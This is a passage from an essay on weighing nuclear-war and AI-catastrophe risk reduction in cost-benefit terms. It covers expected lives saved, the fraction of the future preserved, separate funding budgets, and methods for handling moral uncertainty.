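Setting *L* at 1 for every AI catastrophe only raises the AI benefit from 0.009% to 0.010% here, but the error is larger if the treaty mainly prevents milder catastrophes. An average *L* of 0.9 could mean that 80% of AI catastrophes have an *L* of 1 and 20% have an *L* of 0.5. If the treaty prevented only the milder ones, the AI benefit would be 0.005%, no larger than the nuclear one. Someone who thinks a takeover is equally likely to have an *L* of 1 or 0.4 should use the average, 0.7.

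Nuclear wars vary even more. Suppose 90% of them would be small, with an *L* of 0.01, and 10% would be large, with an *L* of 0.41. The average is 0.05. If the treaty prevented only small wars, it would save 0.001% of the future by preventing nuclear war, and if it prevented only large ones, 0.041%. The calculation should give each kind of war its own line:

**Benefit = Σ (fall in the probability of each kind of catastrophe × *L* of that kind)**

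Uncertainty about future arsenals causes the same problem. Shulman pointed out that the world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the peak of the Cold War and could afford far more today. A new arms race would make a war more destructive and probably more likely, so the treaty could also lower the chance of war by more. Suppose there is an even chance of an arms race. With one, the treaty lowers the chance of war by 0.18 points and a war has an *L* of 0.09. Without one, the figures are 0.02 points and 0.01. The averages are still 0.1 points and 0.05. Multiplying them gives 0.005%, but the right answer is the average of the two products, 0.0082%.

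### One total or two accounts?

Using a single unit makes it easy to compare very different programmes. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* estimates the cost of saving the equivalent of one human life, counting only people alive now. By that measure, work on existential risks is about as cost-effective as work on global health, animal welfare or nuclear war. But someone who read only that the treaty saves 2.4 million lives would not learn that most of its long-run benefit comes from reducing AI risk.

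Two separate accounts would show both the 2.4 million lives and the 0.014% of the future. They are enough to choose between two policies if one is better on both counts. But suppose the same money could pay for AI safety research that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.02 points and does nothing about nuclear war.

| Policy | Lives saved | Future value saved |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 2.4 million | 0.014% |
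| AI safety research | 0.8 million | 0.018% |

The treaty saves 1.6 million more lives than the research, and the research saves an additional 0.004% of the future. The research is therefore better only if the whole future is worth more than 40 billion present lives (1.6 million ÷ 0.00004). Bostrom's cautious estimate of future lives is 250,000 times this threshold. In the earlier example with a constant 20% risk of extinction per century, the expected number of future lives equals the threshold.

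Coefficient Giving, a large funder, explains in *Worldview Diversification* why it divides its money among several worldviews, including one that emphasises measurable gains in wellbeing and another that focuses on global catastrophes. It rejects measuring their benefits in a common unit, such as the value of saving a life today, because it thinks the worldviews disagree about what kind of thing matters as well as how much. It divides the money according to how credible it finds each worldview, but admits that it has no precise formula.

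A funder with separate budgets for saving lives and protecting the long-run future may reject an intervention that is worth its cost when both benefits are counted. Suppose the treaty costs $20 billion to negotiate and enforce. At up to $5,000 per life saved, the funder could justify spending $12 billion from the first budget, and might justify $14 billion from the second. Neither amount covers the cost alone, but the combined $26 billion does. The funder should split the cost between the budgets, using each only for the benefits it is meant to fund.

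Under the policy that Shulman and Thornley propose, governments would also count two amounts: what citizens will pay for their own safety and what they will pay to uphold their moral commitments. Both are in dollars, so a government can add them. The US Department of Justice has set a precedent by counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

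If Americans faced the same risk as everyone else, the treaty would save about 100,000 of them, a benefit worth $1 trillion. The $5 a year from each American for the far future would add less than $2 billion a year, so reducing the risk of nuclear war would still provide most of the benefit. This exchange rate depends on what voters care about, so it suits a democracy, but it doesn't measure how much the future is worth.

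### Weighting the moral views

People who are unsure which moral view is right could combine the accounts by giving each view a weight. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines the most prominent method, which treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty:

**Score of a policy = Σ (probability that a moral view is right × value of the policy on that view)**

Suppose someone is 99% sure that only present lives count, gives the total view the other 1%, and expects 10¹⁶ future lives. If a life is worth the same on both views, the treaty scores about 14 billion and the research about 18 billion. The research wins because of the total view, which this person thinks is almost certainly wrong. The treaty would win only if the probability of the total view fell below about 1 in 250,000. Greaves and Ord show more generally, in *Moral uncertainty about population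 axiology*, that as the number of lives at stake grows, the method increasingly favours the total view and some similar views, even if they seem unlikely to be right.

The assumption that a life is worth the same on both views is hard to defend. Baker points out that for any moral theory, there is another that gives the same verdicts but holds that everything matters, say, a thousand times more. It is hard to see how anyone could rule out the second theory, and including it would change the score.

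One way around this is to rescale each view's values so that they vary equally across the available options. With only the treaty and the research to choose between, whichever view had more than half the probability would always win. But the result would be the same whether the future held 40 billion lives or 10¹⁶, and Baker rejects rescaling because it ignores how much is at stake. Another method is to imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. They might agree to fund part of each policy, but the outcome would depend on the bargaining rules.

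A weighted score can help someone make their own decision, but it is a poor way to publish a result because readers may weigh lives against future value differently. It is better to publish the lives saved and the future value saved separately, and to state how much the future would have to be worth for the choice to change.

### Which standard for which work?

Shulman has a practical rule for deciding which account to use. In the 2020 discussion, he put the chance that nuclear weapons alone would directly cause extinction by 2100 far below 0.1%, so he judges nuclear projects mainly by the deaths and disruption they prevent, the kind of standard that the charity evaluator GiveWell applies to health programmes. He judges food aid for neutral countries the same way. For the sake of future generations, he would put AI first and give some weight to biological risks.

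A food programme shows what this rule assumes. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 5%, and the programme would prevent 2% of the 2 billion deaths, or 40 million. In expectation it saves 2 million lives, as many as the treaty saves by making war less likely. If it also prevented 2% of the long-run damage, the *L* of a nuclear war would fall from 0.05 to 0.049, and the programme would save 0.005% of the future, also as much as the treaty.

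Leaving out long-term effects is therefore reasonable only if feeding people in neutral countries does much less for the distant future than for the number of survivors. That is plausible if most of the lasting harm comes from the destruction of democracies or a change in who builds advanced AI, since this food aid would hardly affect either. It is much less plausible if the main danger is that famine would make civilisation collapse everywhere.
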